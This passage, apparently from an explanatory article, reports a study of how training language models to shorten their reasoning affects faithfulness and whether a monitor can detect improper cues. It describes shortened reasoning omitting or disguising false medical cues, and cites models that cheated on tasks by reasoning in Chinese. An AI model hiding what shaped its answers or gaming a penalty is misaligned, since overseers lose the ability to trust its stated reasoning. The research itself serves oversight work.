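where a is the share of correct predictions. Before the training, observers predicted Qwen3-8B's decisions correctly 68.3% of the time without its reasoning and 77.8% with it. The reasoning therefore removed about 30% of their errors. The table gives this score for each model, averaged over seven sets of decisions.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
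|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% |
| Fixed limit | 29.0% | 29.6% | 38.5% |
| Relative length | 23.0% | 33.1% | 29.7% |
| Requested length, 512 tokens | 24.6% | 30.6% | 21.5% |
| Requested length, 1,000 tokens | 24.3% | 26.4% | 21.3% |
| Requested length, 3,000 tokens | 26.4% | 25.3% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases, but shorter reasoning wasn't the main cause. Relative-length training shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, and its score went up. Olmo3-7B with a target of 3,000 tokens had the lowest score in the table, even though its reasoning was nearly three times as long as the shortened Qwen3-8B reasoning.

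Most of the loss came from models becoming less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B based its diabetes decisions almost entirely on the patient's glucose level, and its reasoning cited glucose as the basis. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, its reasoning still cited glucose, but its decisions no longer reliably followed the glucose level. Its score on these patients fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

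### What an outside reader can detect

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability, meaning whether a reader who sees only the reasoning can tell that something improper influenced the answer. The reader was again a language model. The researchers added a cue to the question, such as a user's political views or a sentence claiming that most doctors choose a particular wrong diagnosis. They scored from 0 to 1 how well the reader detected the cue's influence.

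Shortening the reasoning hardly affected the detection of political and other personal preferences. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. One short chain includes the explicit statement "Since Greg is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects". A statement like this takes only one sentence, so it can remain after heavy cuts.

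The false medical cues were easier to hide. Most of the training lowered the score by 0.1 or less, but the 512-token target lowered it by more than 0.2 on all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. In some cases the shortened reasoning no longer mentioned the cue. In others it presented the cue as agreeing with the model's own medical judgment, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma". A reader would have little reason to suspect that the colleagues' supposed opinion had decided the answer.

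Scores depended more on how much the training had shortened a model's usual reasoning than on how long the shortened reasoning was. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B with the fixed limit, but it scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Some models also followed the medical cues more often after training, so the training had changed their answers as well as their explanations.

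Two earlier studies, each testing only one kind of length penalty, had produced conflicting results on whether such penalties hide these influences. As Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe the studies, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although models learned to cheat on their tasks by reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this in simple artificial tasks.

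The October results suggest both could be right, since moderate shortening did little harm and severe shortening did more. But the studies also used different tasks and penalties, so the disagreement isn't fully settled. The newer study tested only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on simple decisions rather than the long tasks that agents carry out. It also changed the models by training them. Repeating the tests on a current model at low and high effort, or with and without a request for concise steps, would show whether users who shorten the reasoning themselves face the same problem.
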